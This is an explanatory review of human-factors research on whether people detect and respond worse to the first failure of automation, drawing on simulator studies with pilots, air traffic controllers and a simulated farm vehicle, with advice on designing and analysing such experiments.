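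The designers first ask experts and future users what could go wrong with the surroundings, other people, other equipment or the new system. They then choose events that test a particular concern, such as complacency. They rate each event as low, medium or high based on how much it would disrupt the participant at the time and affect later trials. Events rated low or medium can go among the normal trials, but highly disruptive ones must come at the end.

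Foyle and Hooey's examples come from two simulator experiments on guiding aircraft around an airport:

| Event | Disruptiveness | Reason for the rating |
|---|---|---|
| The controller sends the aircraft to the wrong concourse | Low | Controllers often amend instructions in real operations |
| Unexpected stop lights appear on the taxiway | Medium | Pilots have to brake hard, but nothing happens to those who miss the lights |
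| An aircraft missing from the electronic map crosses the pilot's path | Medium | It is alarming, but pilots blame the airport's surveillance and go on trusting the map |
| The captain's display shows a wrong route | High | The crew may argue and stop trusting the system |

The last of these did cause friction. One first officer sharply told the captain to communicate more.

Two of these events also differ in the feedback pilots got after a miss. Pilots who failed to notice the stop lights got none, so a later set of lights would have been new to them. If pilots had not noticed the wrong concourse after 45 seconds, the controller corrected the instruction, which gave them a chance to realise their mistake. Researchers who compare first and later failures need to report whether participants got feedback after a miss.

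Practice is harder to get right. Foyle and Hooey included the stop lights in the training session because such lights weren't standardised, and an untrained pilot might not have known that they meant "brake". Without that training, braking times would have varied widely for reasons unrelated to attention. They advise against including a crossing aircraft in training, because everyone knows to brake for one, and pilots begin to watch for them after seeing more than two or three in a day. Researchers who study automation failures face the same choice. A practice failure teaches people how to respond, but the first failure the researchers record is then the person's second. Researchers can sometimes teach the response without the surprise, for example by asking people to take over from automation that is working.

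Saving the most disruptive event for a single final trial keeps it from affecting the earlier data, and is the closest this method comes to a true first failure. Foyle and Hooey acknowledge that such a trial often lacks statistical power, since each participant supplies one data point, and that researchers often can't use it to compare conditions. They value it mainly for what it suggests about the equipment. The final trial may also be less surprising than it seems, because pilots who have already met stop lights and an unmapped aircraft know that the simulator contains surprises, even if the display has never failed.

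### Comparing people at the same point in the session

The order problem disappears if researchers stop comparing a person's first failure with the same person's second. They can instead give different people different histories and compare them at the same moment, as in this hypothetical one-hour session:

| Group | After 15 minutes | After 50 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier failure | The automation misses a fault | The automation misses a fault |
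| No earlier failure | The automation corrects the fault | The automation misses a fault |
| Manual work | The person has to catch the fault | The person has to catch the fault |

After 50 minutes, the first two groups have had equal practice and are equally tired, but only one has had a failure. If that group detects the fault more often, the earlier failure is the likely reason. This design needs many participants. Even for a difference as large as 50 against 80 per cent, it would need three groups of 45, or 135 people.

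The experimenter must also decide what to tell people who miss the failure after 15 minutes. If the experimenter says nothing, many members of the earlier-failure group will be in the same position as people who have had no failure, and the difference between the groups will shrink. If the experimenter tells them, everyone in the earlier-failure group will know that the system has failed, but hearing this from an experimenter may change behaviour more than finding out alone. Both choices are acceptable, but they address slightly different questions.

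The manual group shows how hard the fault is to notice after 50 minutes when no automation is involved. *Detecting a Single Automation Failure* (Bowden, Griffiths and colleagues, 2023) included a manual condition in a simulated air traffic control task where the automation failed to deal with one conflict. But people working by hand have more events to catch, as in Molloy and Parasuraman's experiment. Removing the extra events would make the target event equally rare in both groups but would leave the manual group with much less to do.

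Researchers can also vary when the first failure comes, so that the result doesn't depend on one moment and early participants can't tell later ones when to expect it. Unless the study recruits more people, this leaves fewer at each failure time. To separate the effect of a long faultless run from that of a long session, some participants would also have to work by hand for half an hour before the automation starts, so that they are as tired as the others but have seen less of the automation.

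Telling people how reliable automation will be is an easier way to vary their expectations than giving them a long history with it. Bowden and colleagues told participants that reliability would either stay constant or vary over time, and timed each person's only failure to come when they expected high or low reliability. But being told that a system is reliable may not have the same effect as using it for years.

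### Using evidence from outside the experiment

Bayesian estimation combines the data with a *prior*, an assumption about which detection rates were plausible beforehand. Suppose 10 of 20 people in one group detect the failure, and 16 of 20 in a second group do. If every rate from 0 to 100 per cent was equally plausible beforehand, there is about a 97 per cent probability that the second group's true rate is higher. The 95 per cent range for the difference runs from about zero to a little over 50 percentage points. Reporting these figures is more informative than reporting only "not significant", and it makes the uncertainty hard to overlook.

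A stronger prior narrows the range of a Bayesian estimate by adding imaginary observations to the real ones. Suppose earlier work makes a researcher expect about 65 per cent detection in both groups, and the researcher gives that expectation the weight of 20 extra people per group, 13 of whom caught the failure. The estimates change from 10 out of 20 and 16 out of 20 to 23 out of 40 and 29 out of 40, and the difference falls from 30 points to 15. A different prior would give a different answer, so a Bayesian analysis of a small first-failure study should show the results under several priors.

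Pooling studies adds real observations. In *Predicting the Unpredictable*, Hooey, Wickens and colleagues (2009) combined miss rates from 26 studies of pilots, many of them too small to support firm conclusions alone. They included only events with a clear onset and an obvious response, and only pilots who had received no training about the event and no hint that it might occur. They divided total misses by total opportunities. If one study had 1 miss in 5 and another had 30 in 50, the pooled rate would be 31 in 55, or 56 per cent, whereas the average of the two rates would be 40 per cent. But their miss rate for events during departure came from a single study with eight pilots. If each pilot met one event and half missed it, the Wilson interval would run from about 22 to 78 per cent.

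The pooled pilots missed first events more often than later ones, but adding up counts can produce such a difference where none exists. Imagine two studies in which people miss first and later events equally often:

| | First events missed | Later events missed |
|---|---|---|
| Study with an easy event | 2 of 10 (20%) | 18 of 90 (20%) |
| Study with a hard event | 30 of 50 (60%) | 6 of 10 (60%) |
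| Both together | 32 of 60 (53%) | 24 of 100 (24%) |

The pooled rates show a large first-failure effect only because most of the first events came from the study with the hard event. Something similar may have affected the real data. Wickens and colleagues, who analysed 25 studies in much the same way, report that more of the first-event studies used a display that draws the flight path as a highway in the sky. Pilots with that display looked outside less and missed more events. The researchers could not simply compare events under matching conditions, because their five variables produced 64 combinations, several of which had no data.

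A safer method would be to calculate the difference between first and later events within each study and then combine the differences. This would exclude the many studies that tested only one kind of event. Adding up all later events also treats several observations from one pilot as if they came from different pilots, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

The pooled events also differ somewhat from first failures as defined here. Many were hazards such as an aircraft on the runway, with no failed automation. Wickens and colleagues counted a failure as a later event even if the earlier one had involved a different system. They compared a pilot's first surprise in the simulator with later surprises, which is relevant to expectancy but less informative about how people respond to repeated failures of one machine.

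Pilots in real accidents, unlike those in experiments, are not expecting a staged failure. Wickens and colleagues originally meant to include accident records, but they found that in nearly all the relevant accidents the pilots had eventually noticed the problem, so there was no useful miss rate. They also found that flight recorders without video or eye tracking rarely showed when the pilots had noticed.

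### A checklist for first-failure studies

- How many people met the first failure, and how wide is the confidence interval around their detection rate? Hundreds of trials without a failure don't narrow it.
- Do the researchers compare the first failure with later failures of the same automation, with a lone failure at another time, or with manual work?
- Had participants already met a failure in practice, or read in the instructions that one might occur?
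- Did the first and later failures come at the same point in the session for different groups, and were the faults equally easy to see?
- Did people who missed the first failure learn of it before the second?
- What happened in the analysis to people who never responded, and how long did they have to respond?
- Did the researchers exclude anyone for expecting a failure, and did they ask before or after it happened?
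- If the study found no effect, how large an effect could it reliably have detected?

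## Is the first failure handled worse than later ones?

Researchers cite some published experiments as evidence that people handle the first failure worst and others as evidence against it. Many more can't settle the question because they average over all the failures in a session. Research with a simulated farm vehicle recorded in detail what people did around each failure. The first error barely changed how often people checked the automation, except perhaps when it came after half an hour of faultless work. But when the automation made a new kind of error after ten of a familiar kind, almost nobody caught it.

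### The experiments cited on each side

Researchers who accept the effect often cite experiments on target cueing, the kind of display for which Merlo, Wickens and Yeh introduced the term in 1999. These displays point the user towards something hidden in a scene. In *Head-Up vs. Head-Down*, Yeh, Wickens and colleagues (2001) had people find targets hidden in terrain, identify them and give their direction, using either a helmet-mounted or a handheld display. In *Head Up versus Head Down*, Yeh, Merlo and colleagues (2003) examined the trade-off between a helmet-mounted display, which clutters the user's view, and a handheld one, which makes the user look back and forth. In one experiment they studied how the accuracy of the cue's location affected this trade-off.

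Target cueing favours a first-failure effect. A wrong cue sends the user to search the wrong place, and someone who has always found the target where the cue pointed has no reason to start anywhere else. After one wrong cue, the user knows to search more widely. How quickly people recognise a wrong cue probably depends on what they know about the target. Wickens, Rehberg and colleagues (2023) showed 56 people an object and then had them find it among 48 objects in a room. Some had help from an arrow, a small map or a picture of the object, which was occasionally wrong. Because they had just seen the object, they could tell when an arrow led them to a different one. It is harder for a person searching terrain for a well-hidden target, because when a patch of ground looks empty, either the cue is wrong or the target is well camouflaged.

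A 2007 experiment by Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman on battlefield engagement decisions is also often cited in support. Its participants worked under time pressure, which leaves less chance to check advice before acting on it.

The contrary evidence comes mainly from aviation. Wickens, Gempler and Morphew (2000) studied displays that predict where nearby aircraft will go. Wickens, Helleberg and Xu (2002) studied free flight, in which pilots choose their own routes and keep clear of other traffic themselves. A prediction based on another aircraft's present course is wrong whenever that aircraft turns. Pilots know that aircraft turn, so they may take a wrong prediction as an ordinary limit of the display rather than a sign that it has broken. They can also see the other aircraft leave its predicted path.

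Counting the citations on each side won't settle whether the first failure is handled worse, because some of the cited experiments didn't test that claim. *Factors That Affect Trust and Reliance on an Automated Aid* (Sanchez, 2006) cites Molloy and Parasuraman's experiment as evidence for the effect and the free-flight study as evidence against it. But Molloy and Parasuraman's experiment had no second failure to compare with the first.

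Sanchez also points out that researchers who varied the reliability of automation usually reported only its average over the session, not when the errors occurred. Suppose one aid gives seven correct answers followed by three wrong ones, and another gives three wrong answers followed by seven correct ones. Both are 70 per cent reliable, but only the first gives its user time to grow confident before it fails.

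### A farm vehicle that missed deer

Sanchez therefore controlled when the errors occurred. His participants operated a simulated farm vehicle for an hour and had to avoid hitting deer. An automated indicator was supposed to turn red and display a warning whenever a deer appeared. Participants could check it by holding down the spacebar to reveal the view outside. If they saw a deer, they had 15 seconds to press another key to steer around it.

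They also had to use the arrow keys to keep a drifting square away from the edge of a box. The simulator accepted only one key at a time, so they had to stop steering the square to check outside. This also let Sanchez record every check directly.

The hour consisted of 240 periods of 15 seconds. The automation made ten errors of one kind, either missed deer or false alarms, and then one error of the opposite kind, so it was about 95 per cent reliable for everyone. For some people the ten errors came throughout the hour, for others only in the first half, and for the rest only in the second half, after 30 minutes of perfect automation. This experiment had 120 participants, some about 20 years old and others about 70, with an average of ten for each combination of age, error type and timing. In a separate experiment, 20 young men who had operated farm vehicles encountered errors throughout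 the hour.

The two kinds of error called for different checks. In the group whose automation missed deer, the indicator was silent for 189 periods, and a deer was present in ten of them, so someone who looked outside during a silent period would find a missed deer about one time in 19. In the false-alarm group, ten of the 60 alarms were false, so checking an alarm would expose an error one time in six. People whose automation missed deer gradually learned to check more during silence, and those who got false alarms learned to check more during alarms.

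Everyone in Sanchez's study also got feedback. Anyone who failed to avoid a deer, or steered to avoid one that wasn't there, saw the word "collision" on the screen and lost an acre from the work completed. Participants therefore had a good chance to learn from the first failure even if they missed it.

### Checking before and after each error

For each error, Sanchez compared the number of people who checked in the period just before it with the number who checked just after. If the first failure has a special effect on reliance, checking should jump after the first error and change less after later ones.

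In general, checking rose gradually as errors accumulated, with no sharp change after each one. Sanchez notes that Riley found something similar in 1996, when people did not reduce their use of an automated aid after each failure.

Sanchez found partial evidence for a first-failure effect only in the group that had half an hour of perfect automation. The table shows, for groups of about ten younger adults, how many more people checked after the first error than before it.

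| When the ten errors came | Checking alarms, after a first false alarm | Checking alarms, after a first missed deer | Checking during silence, after a first false alarm | Checking during silence, after a first missed deer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throughout the hour | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| First half only | +3 | −1 | 0 | −4 |
| Second half only | +3 | +5 | +1 | +1 |

All four numbers in the bottom row are positive, as expected from a first-failure effect, but the evidence is weak. The increase after a first false alarm was three people whether the errors came in the first half or the second, so the long faultless run made no difference there. The increase of five is more notable, but even if five people started checking and nobody stopped, the exact test for paired results gives a p-value of 0.06, without accounting for this being the largest of 12 numbers. The table also shows that four fewer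 people checked during silence after the automation had missed a deer, and if chance can produce a fall of four, a rise of five isn't very surprising.

Most of the rise of five also came from people who began to check alarms, which this system almost always got right. The participants had just learned that the automation could miss a deer, so they needed to look outside when the indicator was silent, but only one more of them did. A first failure may therefore lower people's general confidence in a machine before they work out what kind of mistake it makes. If so, a drop in reliance after the first failure doesn't guarantee better detection of the second.

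Sanchez attributes the lack of a jump when errors began earlier to participants' low initial expectations, which an early error gave them little reason to lower further. Many had checked the automation in the first minute, before it had made any mistakes. Half an hour of perfect performance raised their expectations, and during that time they relied on the automation more and more, especially when it was silent.

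The faultless run also helped people learn faster where to check, which runs against the idea that it simply makes them careless. When the errors came only in the second half, people began checking in the right places soon after the first few. In the other groups, this didn't happen until the last 30 minutes, even among people who had met all ten errors of the familiar kind in the first half. Sanchez attributes the faster learning to familiarity with the system. After half an hour with working automation, people knew what normal operation looked like and had had time to master the steering task, so perhaps they could give more thought to the errors.

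This analysis covers only checking, so it doesn't show whether people caught the first error less often than the second or third. But Sanchez did report detection for the final error, which differed from all the others.

### The first error of a new kind

Participants who had experienced ten false alarms now encountered their first missed deer, and those who had experienced ten missed deer now encountered their first false alarm. Only 17 of the 140 participants in the two experiments (12 per cent) caught this error, though they had caught 54 per cent of the others. The Wilson interval for the 12 per cent is about 8 to 19 per cent, so sampling error is very unlikely to explain a gap this large.

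A missed deer was the familiar error for half the participants and the unfamiliar one for the other half, so the type of error alone doesn't explain why unfamiliar errors were harder. Fatigue may have contributed, since the unfamiliar error came last, but people were still learning to catch the familiar errors late in the session.

A better explanation is that people had learned where errors came from and stopped looking elsewhere. This was sensible, since in the false-alarm group only one of 180 silent periods had a deer, and every check meant leaving the steering task. Someone who checked only alarms would catch ten of the eleven errors and lose just one acre by missing the other. The same policy would be a poor one in a real vehicle if the missed error could destroy the machine.

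The two groups probably caught the error at different rates, which the overall figure of 12 per cent does not show. At least 70 per cent of the farmers whose automation missed deer kept checking alarms throughout the hour, and anyone who checked the final alarm should have seen that there was no deer. If seven of these ten farmers caught the error, only ten of the other 130 participants did.

Whether this counts as a first-failure effect depends on how one classifies failures. The error was the eleventh that these people had met from this automation, so by the usual definition it was a later failure, and they handled it far worse than the earlier ones. But it was also the first of its kind, and if it is classified that way, it is the strongest evidence in Sanchez's data that people handle first failures badly. Either way, people learned to catch the kind of failure they had met but didn't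 become more vigilant in general, and their habits left them exposed to the other kind.

Some of the conflict in the literature may come from whether the faults repeat or differ. People can learn to recognize a repeated fault, so detection should improve after the first failure. If each fault is different, people may miss the fourth as readily as the first. Averaging over a mixture of repeated and different faults would hide both results.

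### Whether the first failure costs more trust

In the other sense of the first-failure effect, the first failure reduces trust more than later ones do. Sanchez reports that Wickens and Xu thought the size of this effect depended largely on what people had been told beforehand.

Experiments by Lee and Moray in the 1990s, which Sanchez describes, give some support to a first-failure effect. People operated a simulated process with an automatic pump and rated their trust in it from trial to trial. A failure after a period of reliable operation reduced their trust significantly, while an equally large failure after several others had little effect. When the pump failed on every trial for a long time, trust began to rise, perhaps because people got used to the failures.

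But these results may be due to the reliable period that normally precedes a first failure, rather than to the failure being the first. In a run of failures, the second doesn't follow such a period. An experiment could separate the two explanations by letting the automation work perfectly for half an hour, fail once, work perfectly for another half an hour and fail again. If the second failure reduced trust as much as the first, the faultless run would be responsible, and the effect would return whenever a machine had worked without fault for long enough. Having had one failure years ago would then do little to protect operators of reliable equipment.

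*Learning From the Slips of Others* uses the term in a third way, describing the first failure as an anchor that strongly influences how a person deals with the system from then on. If so, people who met errors early should still think poorly of the automation at the end. Sanchez found the opposite. People gave lower ratings of trust and reliability when the errors were more recent, even though everyone met the same number of errors. The session lasted only an hour, which may be too short to judge this, and ten early errors aren't the same as one, but the result is hard to reconcile with a strong anchor.

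A failure doesn't always reduce trust. In *Predictive robot eyes enhance attentional guidance in cooperative human–robot interaction*, about 40 people rated their trust in a robot that used its eyes to direct their attention. Their trust fell after a block of trials without errors, rose after a failure, and rose again by the final rating. The researchers hadn't expected this. People may still have been getting used to the robot, and their growing familiarity may have outweighed the harm done by the failure. There was no comparison group that worked for equally long without a failure, so we can't tell whether the failure caused the rise in trust.

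### What might separate the results

The length of the faultless run is the most obvious possible explanation for why only some experiments find a first-failure effect. The only hint of such an effect on checking in Sanchez's experiment came after the longest run, and Lee and Moray's ratings also fit this explanation. But even half an hour may be too short for people to build up the confidence that a first failure is supposed to destroy, which may be why some laboratory experiments find no effect.

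People's initial expectations also matter. Someone who has been warned that an aid makes mistakes already knows what the first failure would otherwise have taught them, which is why Wickens and Xu stress instructions so heavily. But people can be suspicious without a warning, as the early checking by Sanchez's participants shows. An experimenter who says nothing about reliability therefore can't assume that participants begin by trusting the automation.

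Experience with other machines also affects how people interpret a failure. The farmers relied on alarms less than other young adults did when errors came throughout the hour, even though the two groups rated their trust similarly. Sanchez suggests that farm automation rarely makes errors unless something has broken permanently, so the farmers may have taken an error to mean that the system was damaged. They would also have known that a collision during harvest is expensive. Someone who takes the first failure for a permanent fault, rather than an occasional lapse, has good reason to change their behavior more after it than after the second.

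Workload could widen or narrow the gap between the first failure and later ones. A busy person has less time to check and is more likely to miss the first failure, but is also less able to act on what they learned from it. In Sanchez's experiment, people whose automation missed deer had to look outside during long silent periods, and this extra checking made them worse at the steering task than people who got false alarms. Dixon and Wickens found the same tradeoff in 2003 in a simulation of flying drones, where people whose alarm missed faults found fewer targets than those whose alarm gave false warnings.

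## Do trained pilots and air traffic controllers miss the first failure?

Trained pilots and controllers often miss rare events in simulators. It is much less clear whether they miss the first failure of an automated system more often than later ones. Most of the flight experiments surprised pilots with something other than an automation failure, such as another aircraft on the runway, and most experiments with failing autopilots gave each pilot many failures. In the experiment that came closest to testing a true first failure, working controllers used a computer that missed one conflict between aircraft, but there was no second miss to compare with the first.

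Professionals might do better than students because they know what normal flight looks like on their instruments, their procedures require regular checks, and a missed fault could kill people. But they have also seen their equipment work thousands of times. In December 1972, the crew of an Eastern Air Lines L-1011 near Miami accidentally disengaged their autopilot and didn't notice. They also missed the low-altitude alert that followed, and the airliner crashed in the Everglades. Under a narrow definition nothing failed, since the crew had switched the autopilot off themselves, but they lost its support without being notified.

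Wickens and colleagues, who mention this crash, argue that noticing is the weak point in such cases. A pilot facing an unexpected event has to notice it, work out what it means and respond. Low expectation can slow all three steps, and the pilot may never notice the event. They cite a 1996 study by Jones and Endsley, which found that most breakdowns in pilots' awareness of their situation occurred in noticing rather than in later reasoning.

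### Surprises outside the window

A head-up display projects flight data onto a transparent screen in front of the pilot, who can then read speed and altitude while looking outside. In a 1980 simulator study by Fischer, Haines and Price, pilots were more likely to miss an aircraft that had strayed onto the runway when they flew with a head-up display than when they flew without one. Fischer and colleagues didn't test whether the difference could be due to chance, but a 2000 meta-analysis by Fadden, Wickens and Ververs confirmed that it was reliable for very rare events, even though head-up displays helped pilots with most tasks.

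These experiments are about attention, and no automation has to fail for a pilot to overlook an aircraft on a runway. The same is true of many events in the simulator studies that Wickens and colleagues pooled. The events they list can be sorted roughly as follows:

| Event | Has the automation failed? |
|---|---|
| Another aircraft on the runway or in the flight path | No, unless a traffic display should have shown it |
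| A radio tower near the flight path | No, unless a terrain display should have shown it |
| A runway that is out of line with the one on the pilot's display | Yes, because the display is wrong |
| A warning light on the instrument panel | No, the warning is working, though the equipment it monitors may have failed |
| A severe weather alert | No |

In an automation miss, the warning light stays dark and the pilot has to find the fault without it. Overlooking a lit warning light is also a serious problem, but it is close to the reverse, because the automation worked.

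Pilots missed 32 per cent of the events overall. The gap between first and later events depended on where the event appeared:

| Where the event appeared | Missed when it was the pilot's first or only event | Missed when it came after another |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the window | 50% | 23% |
| Inside the cockpit | 41% | 41% |

Pilots missed first events outside the window more than twice as often as later ones. Inside the cockpit, it made no difference whether the event was the first. This weakens the pooled data as evidence of a first-failure effect, because automation failures usually show up inside the cockpit, on an instrument or display. Wickens and colleagues were surprised by the result and suspected that other differences between the studies had hidden the effect. They may be right, but the cockpit events still wouldn't be evidence for it.

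Even the gap of 27 percentage points for outside events is probably too large, because highway-in-the-sky displays were more common in the studies of first events. Pilots missed 55 per cent of first outside events when they had such a display and 33 per cent when they didn't. Few of the later events involved one, so it is fairer to compare the 33 per cent with the 23 per cent missed for later events. This reduces the gap to about 10 points, but the correction is rough because the studies also differed in other ways.

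The same imbalance seems to have distorted the results for head-up displays. Pilots with a head-up display missed 40 per cent of later events, compared with 28 per cent for pilots without one. For first events the difference was reversed, at 37 per cent with the display and 48 per cent without, but it was not statistically significant. No study had both a head-up display and a highway in the sky, so all the pilots with highways were in the group without head-up displays, and they raised that group's miss rate for first events.

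Wickens and colleagues also compared these miss rates with their computer model's predictions. The model moves a simulated eye around the cockpit, sending it more often to places that stand out, take little effort to reach, tend to change or matter to the task. They set the pilot's expectation of the event to zero for a first event and to 0.2, on a scale from 0 to 1, for a later one.

The real gap between first and later events outside the window was 27 points, 2.7 times the predicted gap, which works out to 10 points. Wickens and colleagues offer two explanations. The highway displays may have exaggerated the real gap, or a first failure may differ in kind from later ones, so that going from no expectation to a little matters more than the model assumes. The data don't require the second explanation, because the real gap is also about 10 points once the highway displays are removed. That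 match may be luck, but it means the pooled data give little reason to think first events have a larger effect than the model predicts.

### Autopilots that fail repeatedly

Experiments with failing autopilots are more relevant to first failures because the automation itself fails. But researchers normally exposed each pilot to many failures. *Is Something Wrong?* (Gawron, 2019) reviews several of these experiments, which go back to the 1960s.

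In a simulator experiment that Vreuls, Barneby and colleagues reported in 1968, the autopilot failed during the final approach to landing. It either went dead or drifted, turning or pitching the aircraft by a quarter of a degree per second. Pilots missed 39 of 216 dead autopilots (18 per cent) but only 5 of 216 drifts (2 per cent). Without a caution light, they took an average of 15.7 seconds to detect a dead autopilot and 7.2 seconds to detect a drift. A caution light reduced the number of misses.

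Pilots noticed a gentle drift more readily than a complete loss of control. A drift takes the aircraft steadily away from where it should be, whereas an aircraft whose autopilot has died may stay roughly on course for a while, leaving the pilot little to see. A failure with no visible effect at first is therefore harder to catch than one that immediately causes a small error. The loss of the satellite signal on the Royal Majesty was so hard to notice for the same reason.

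Pilots who noticed the failure didn't always respond correctly. Some misjudged whether the fault was in pitch or roll, some disconnected the part of the autopilot that was still working, and some disconnected all of it. Researchers who record only whether a pilot detected a failure would count all of these cases as successes.

Flying experience evidently doesn't make subtle failures obvious. In 1997, Beringer and Harris tested 24 pilots with 290 to 10,000 flight hours. When the autopilot suddenly rolled the aircraft, the pilots responded in 1.1 to 4.9 seconds. When the attitude indicator, which shows whether the wings and nose are level, began to drift slowly, they took 12.7 to 263 seconds. Gawron doesn't say whether the slowest pilots were the least experienced.

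But some professionals have caught every failure of the automation. In a 1977 experiment by Ephrath and Curry, 15 professional pilots landed a simulator in weather that gave them no view outside. The autopilot controlled the aircraft's side-to-side axis, its up-and-down axis, both, or neither. The pilots caught every failure on an axis the autopilot was controlling, but they missed some on axes they were flying by hand and took longer to detect the others.

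Kessel and Wickens found the reverse in a series of experiments that began a year later. Their participants either tracked a moving target on a screen by hand or watched a computer track it, and the way the controls responded sometimes changed. Those who tracked by hand detected the change faster and more accurately than those who watched.

Rouse suggested in 1981 that both results could be right, because controlling a system helps people detect a failure only if they can feel or see the fault through the controls and have attention to spare. Otherwise, controlling just adds work. A person tracking a target has little else to do, but a pilot landing blind by hand is already very busy, so automation frees attention to watch for faults. Further work by Wickens and Kessel supports the general idea that the kind of competing work matters. Mental arithmetic made people worse at detecting failures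 when they were watching the computer, while a second tracking task made them worse when they were in control.

Whether people detect faults better when flying by hand depends on what they do with the attention that automation frees. The pilots in Ephrath and Curry's experiment had an obvious reason to use it to watch for faults, since they were seconds from the ground and failures happened repeatedly. A pilot in cruise who has never seen their autopilot fail may use it for something else.

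The engine-monitoring task described earlier, in which people also fly and manage fuel by hand, allows a more direct comparison between pilots and non-pilots. According to Gawron, non-pilots detected 70 per cent of engine malfunctions when they monitored the engines themselves, but less than 40 per cent when automation was supposed to do it. Pilots detected less than 60 per cent, apparently also with automation. If so, flying experience helped, but pilots with automation still did worse than non-pilots without it.

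Measuring how much the automation harmed the pilots requires their score without it. The loss was small if they would have caught 65 per cent by hand. If they would have caught 95 per cent, they lost as much as everyone else and scored higher only because they were already better at reading engine gauges.

Galster and Parasuraman reported a similar loss in 2001 for pilots using a cockpit alerting system in a flight simulator. These pilots also faced repeated failures. Together, the engine-monitoring experiments are good evidence that complacency, or something like it, isn't limited to students, but averages over many failures don't show how pilots responded to the first one.

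### Controllers and one missed conflict

One study of air traffic controllers did use a single failure. In the 1990s, aviation planners proposed free flight, in which controllers would manage the overall flow of traffic and step in only if two aircraft came too close. Metzger (2001) explains in *Automated decision aids in future air traffic management* that the idea was attractive because controllers' mental workload already limited how much traffic the airspace could take. But controllers find it harder to predict where aircraft will go when they no longer direct each one, so planners expected to provide a computer that would look for conflicts.

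Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, tested such an aid in two simulator experiments with experienced, fully qualified controllers. In the first experiment, the aid worked reliably, and it improved the controllers' performance and reduced their mental workload.

In the second experiment, the aid failed to point out one conflict late in the scenario, and the controllers had to find it on the radar display themselves. Metzger and Parasuraman found that controllers detected this conflict more often when they had no aid. Because the conflict was the same in both conditions, the researchers could rule out the explanation that the aid had failed on a harder one.

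They also recorded the controllers' eye movements and found that those who missed the conflict while using the aid had looked at the radar display less. So at least part of the problem seems to have been that they neglected the display, not that they failed to understand it. Other simulator work with controllers supports this. When researchers gave a control team more automation, the controller who assists with planning looked less at the radar and more at the decision-support tool. Heavier traffic had the opposite effect.

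Looking less at the radar isn't necessarily a mistake, however. An aid reduces workload partly by letting controllers stop searching for conflicts, and they would gain little from it if they kept searching just as hard. Whether looking less was complacency depends on how often the aid really failed, and one failure in a simulator session doesn't give anyone, including the controllers, much basis for estimating that rate.

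The eye data also can't show that looking less caused the misses. The controllers who looked less may have found the traffic hardest to follow, and they might have missed the conflict even while looking at the radar. An experiment could test this by making some controllers look at the radar at set intervals and checking whether they catch more conflicts than the others.

The difference between working with and without the aid is much like Molloy and Parasuraman's 1996 result with engine gauges, and neither result shows whether the same people would have caught a second failure. Among professionals, researchers have compared first and later failures of much the same aid only for the pilots in the traffic-display studies, and those studies are generally evidence against a first-failure effect.

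### What controllers already know about their tools

Real controllers seldom think of their conflict detectors as having a faultless record. The US system has two, which Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012) describe in *Separation Management*. A short-range alert uses the aircraft's present speed and heading to predict conflicts two or three minutes ahead. A longer-range conflict probe also uses flight plans and can predict conflicts up to 20 minutes ahead. In 2012, controllers generally thought the probe gave far too many false or unnecessary warnings.

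The reliability of such a system is hard to measure because most pairs of aircraft never come near each other. Suppose the probe checks 1,000 pairs, of which 10 are actually in conflict. It warns of nine of them, misses one, and gives 20 false alarms. It has classified 979 pairs correctly, so it is about 98 per cent reliable. But if we leave out the 970 pairs for which it correctly gave no warning, it was right only 9 times out of 30, which is 30 per cent. These numbers are invented, but Rein and colleagues had the same difficulty with the real probe. Its accuracy looked good when they counted all the pairs for which it correctly gave no warning, and poor when they counted none of them.

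A controller could easily see false alarms as the probe's main fault and give very little thought to the times when it gives no alert. The first missed conflict would then surprise even someone who already had a low opinion of the probe. Sanchez's farm-vehicle experiment suggests that this would be dangerous, since people who had learned to look out for false alarms almost never caught the one deer that the automation missed. Nobody seems to have tested this with controllers, but it is a more realistic first failure than one in which the operator has never seen the automation make a mistake.

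The usual advice on how reliable automation has to be doesn't help much with first failures. Rein and colleagues combined 12 studies and estimated that an aid starts to improve performance once it is right about 65 per cent of the time, though the data were consistent with anything from 39 to 72 per cent. An earlier review by Wickens and Dixon reached a similar figure, but it included only studies whose participants had encountered errors in training or at least knew that the automation was imperfect. Its threshold could therefore be too low for people who are about to encounter their first failure.

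### How far skill protects

In the pooled flight data, pilots missed 20 per cent of events while taxiing, 39 per cent while approaching the airport and 47 per cent in cruise. Wickens and colleagues suggest that pilots are more alert near an airport because they expect traffic there. This is a sensible way to divide attention, but it offers the least protection in cruise, when the autopilot does most of the flying and a crew may go for hours without a reason to doubt it.

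Skill with one machine also may not carry over to the failures of another. In *Level of Automation and Failure Frequency Effects on Simulated Lunar Lander Performance*, Marquez and Ramirez had ten instrument-rated pilots land a simulated spacecraft on the Moon. A thruster or the radar failed in 24 of 32 test landings for five of the pilots, and in 8 of 32 for the other five. The automation itself never made a mistake, so the pilots were looking for faults in the spacecraft. The pilots who met more failures were better at identifying them, and whether they landed by hand or let the automation do it made no significant difference.

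Sensitivity was higher in the group with frequent failures. Marquez and Ramirez calculated it by subtracting a value based on the false-alarm rate from one based on the share of real failures that the pilot identified. Expecting failures and reporting them more readily would not explain the difference by itself, because it would have increased false alarms as well as correct reports. The most likely reason is practice, since these pilots had three times as many chances to learn what a bad thruster or a faulty radar looked like. Each group had only five pilots, so some of the difference could also be due to who happened to be in which group. If practice is the reason, even skilled pilots have something to learn from the first few failures of an unfamiliar system, despite practising beforehand as these pilots did.

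Recent experiments haven't settled how professionals handle a first failure. *Mapping the Human Performance Envelope Through Multivariate Information Transfer* describes a new air traffic simulation in which participants worked for eight minutes with extra automation, eight minutes with ordinary tools, and eight minutes in which the extra automation returned but malfunctioned. On average, more than 15 aircraft were on the screen, and participants had up to three conflicts to solve at once. This may be a good way to study people under strain, but eight minutes is a very short run without faults, and the malfunctions always came last, when participants had been working longest.

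Researchers who want many observations of a lone failure still usually test students. For example, *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* tested 204 undergraduates on simulated air traffic control for course credit or 40 Australian dollars, plus a small bonus for good performance. Few simulator studies could afford that many controllers. As a result, most experiments with professionals have too few participants to measure a first failure precisely.

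Pilots also rarely work alone, which gives real crews a protection that many simulator studies leave out. Wickens and colleagues used their model to predict how often pilots would miss completely unexpected events outside the window while using a cockpit display to keep clear of other traffic. It predicted that a single pilot would miss 52 per cent of these events, and 83 per cent while also dealing with an engine failure. If two pilots looked out independently, both would miss the same event about 27 per cent of the time, or about 69 per cent during the engine failure.

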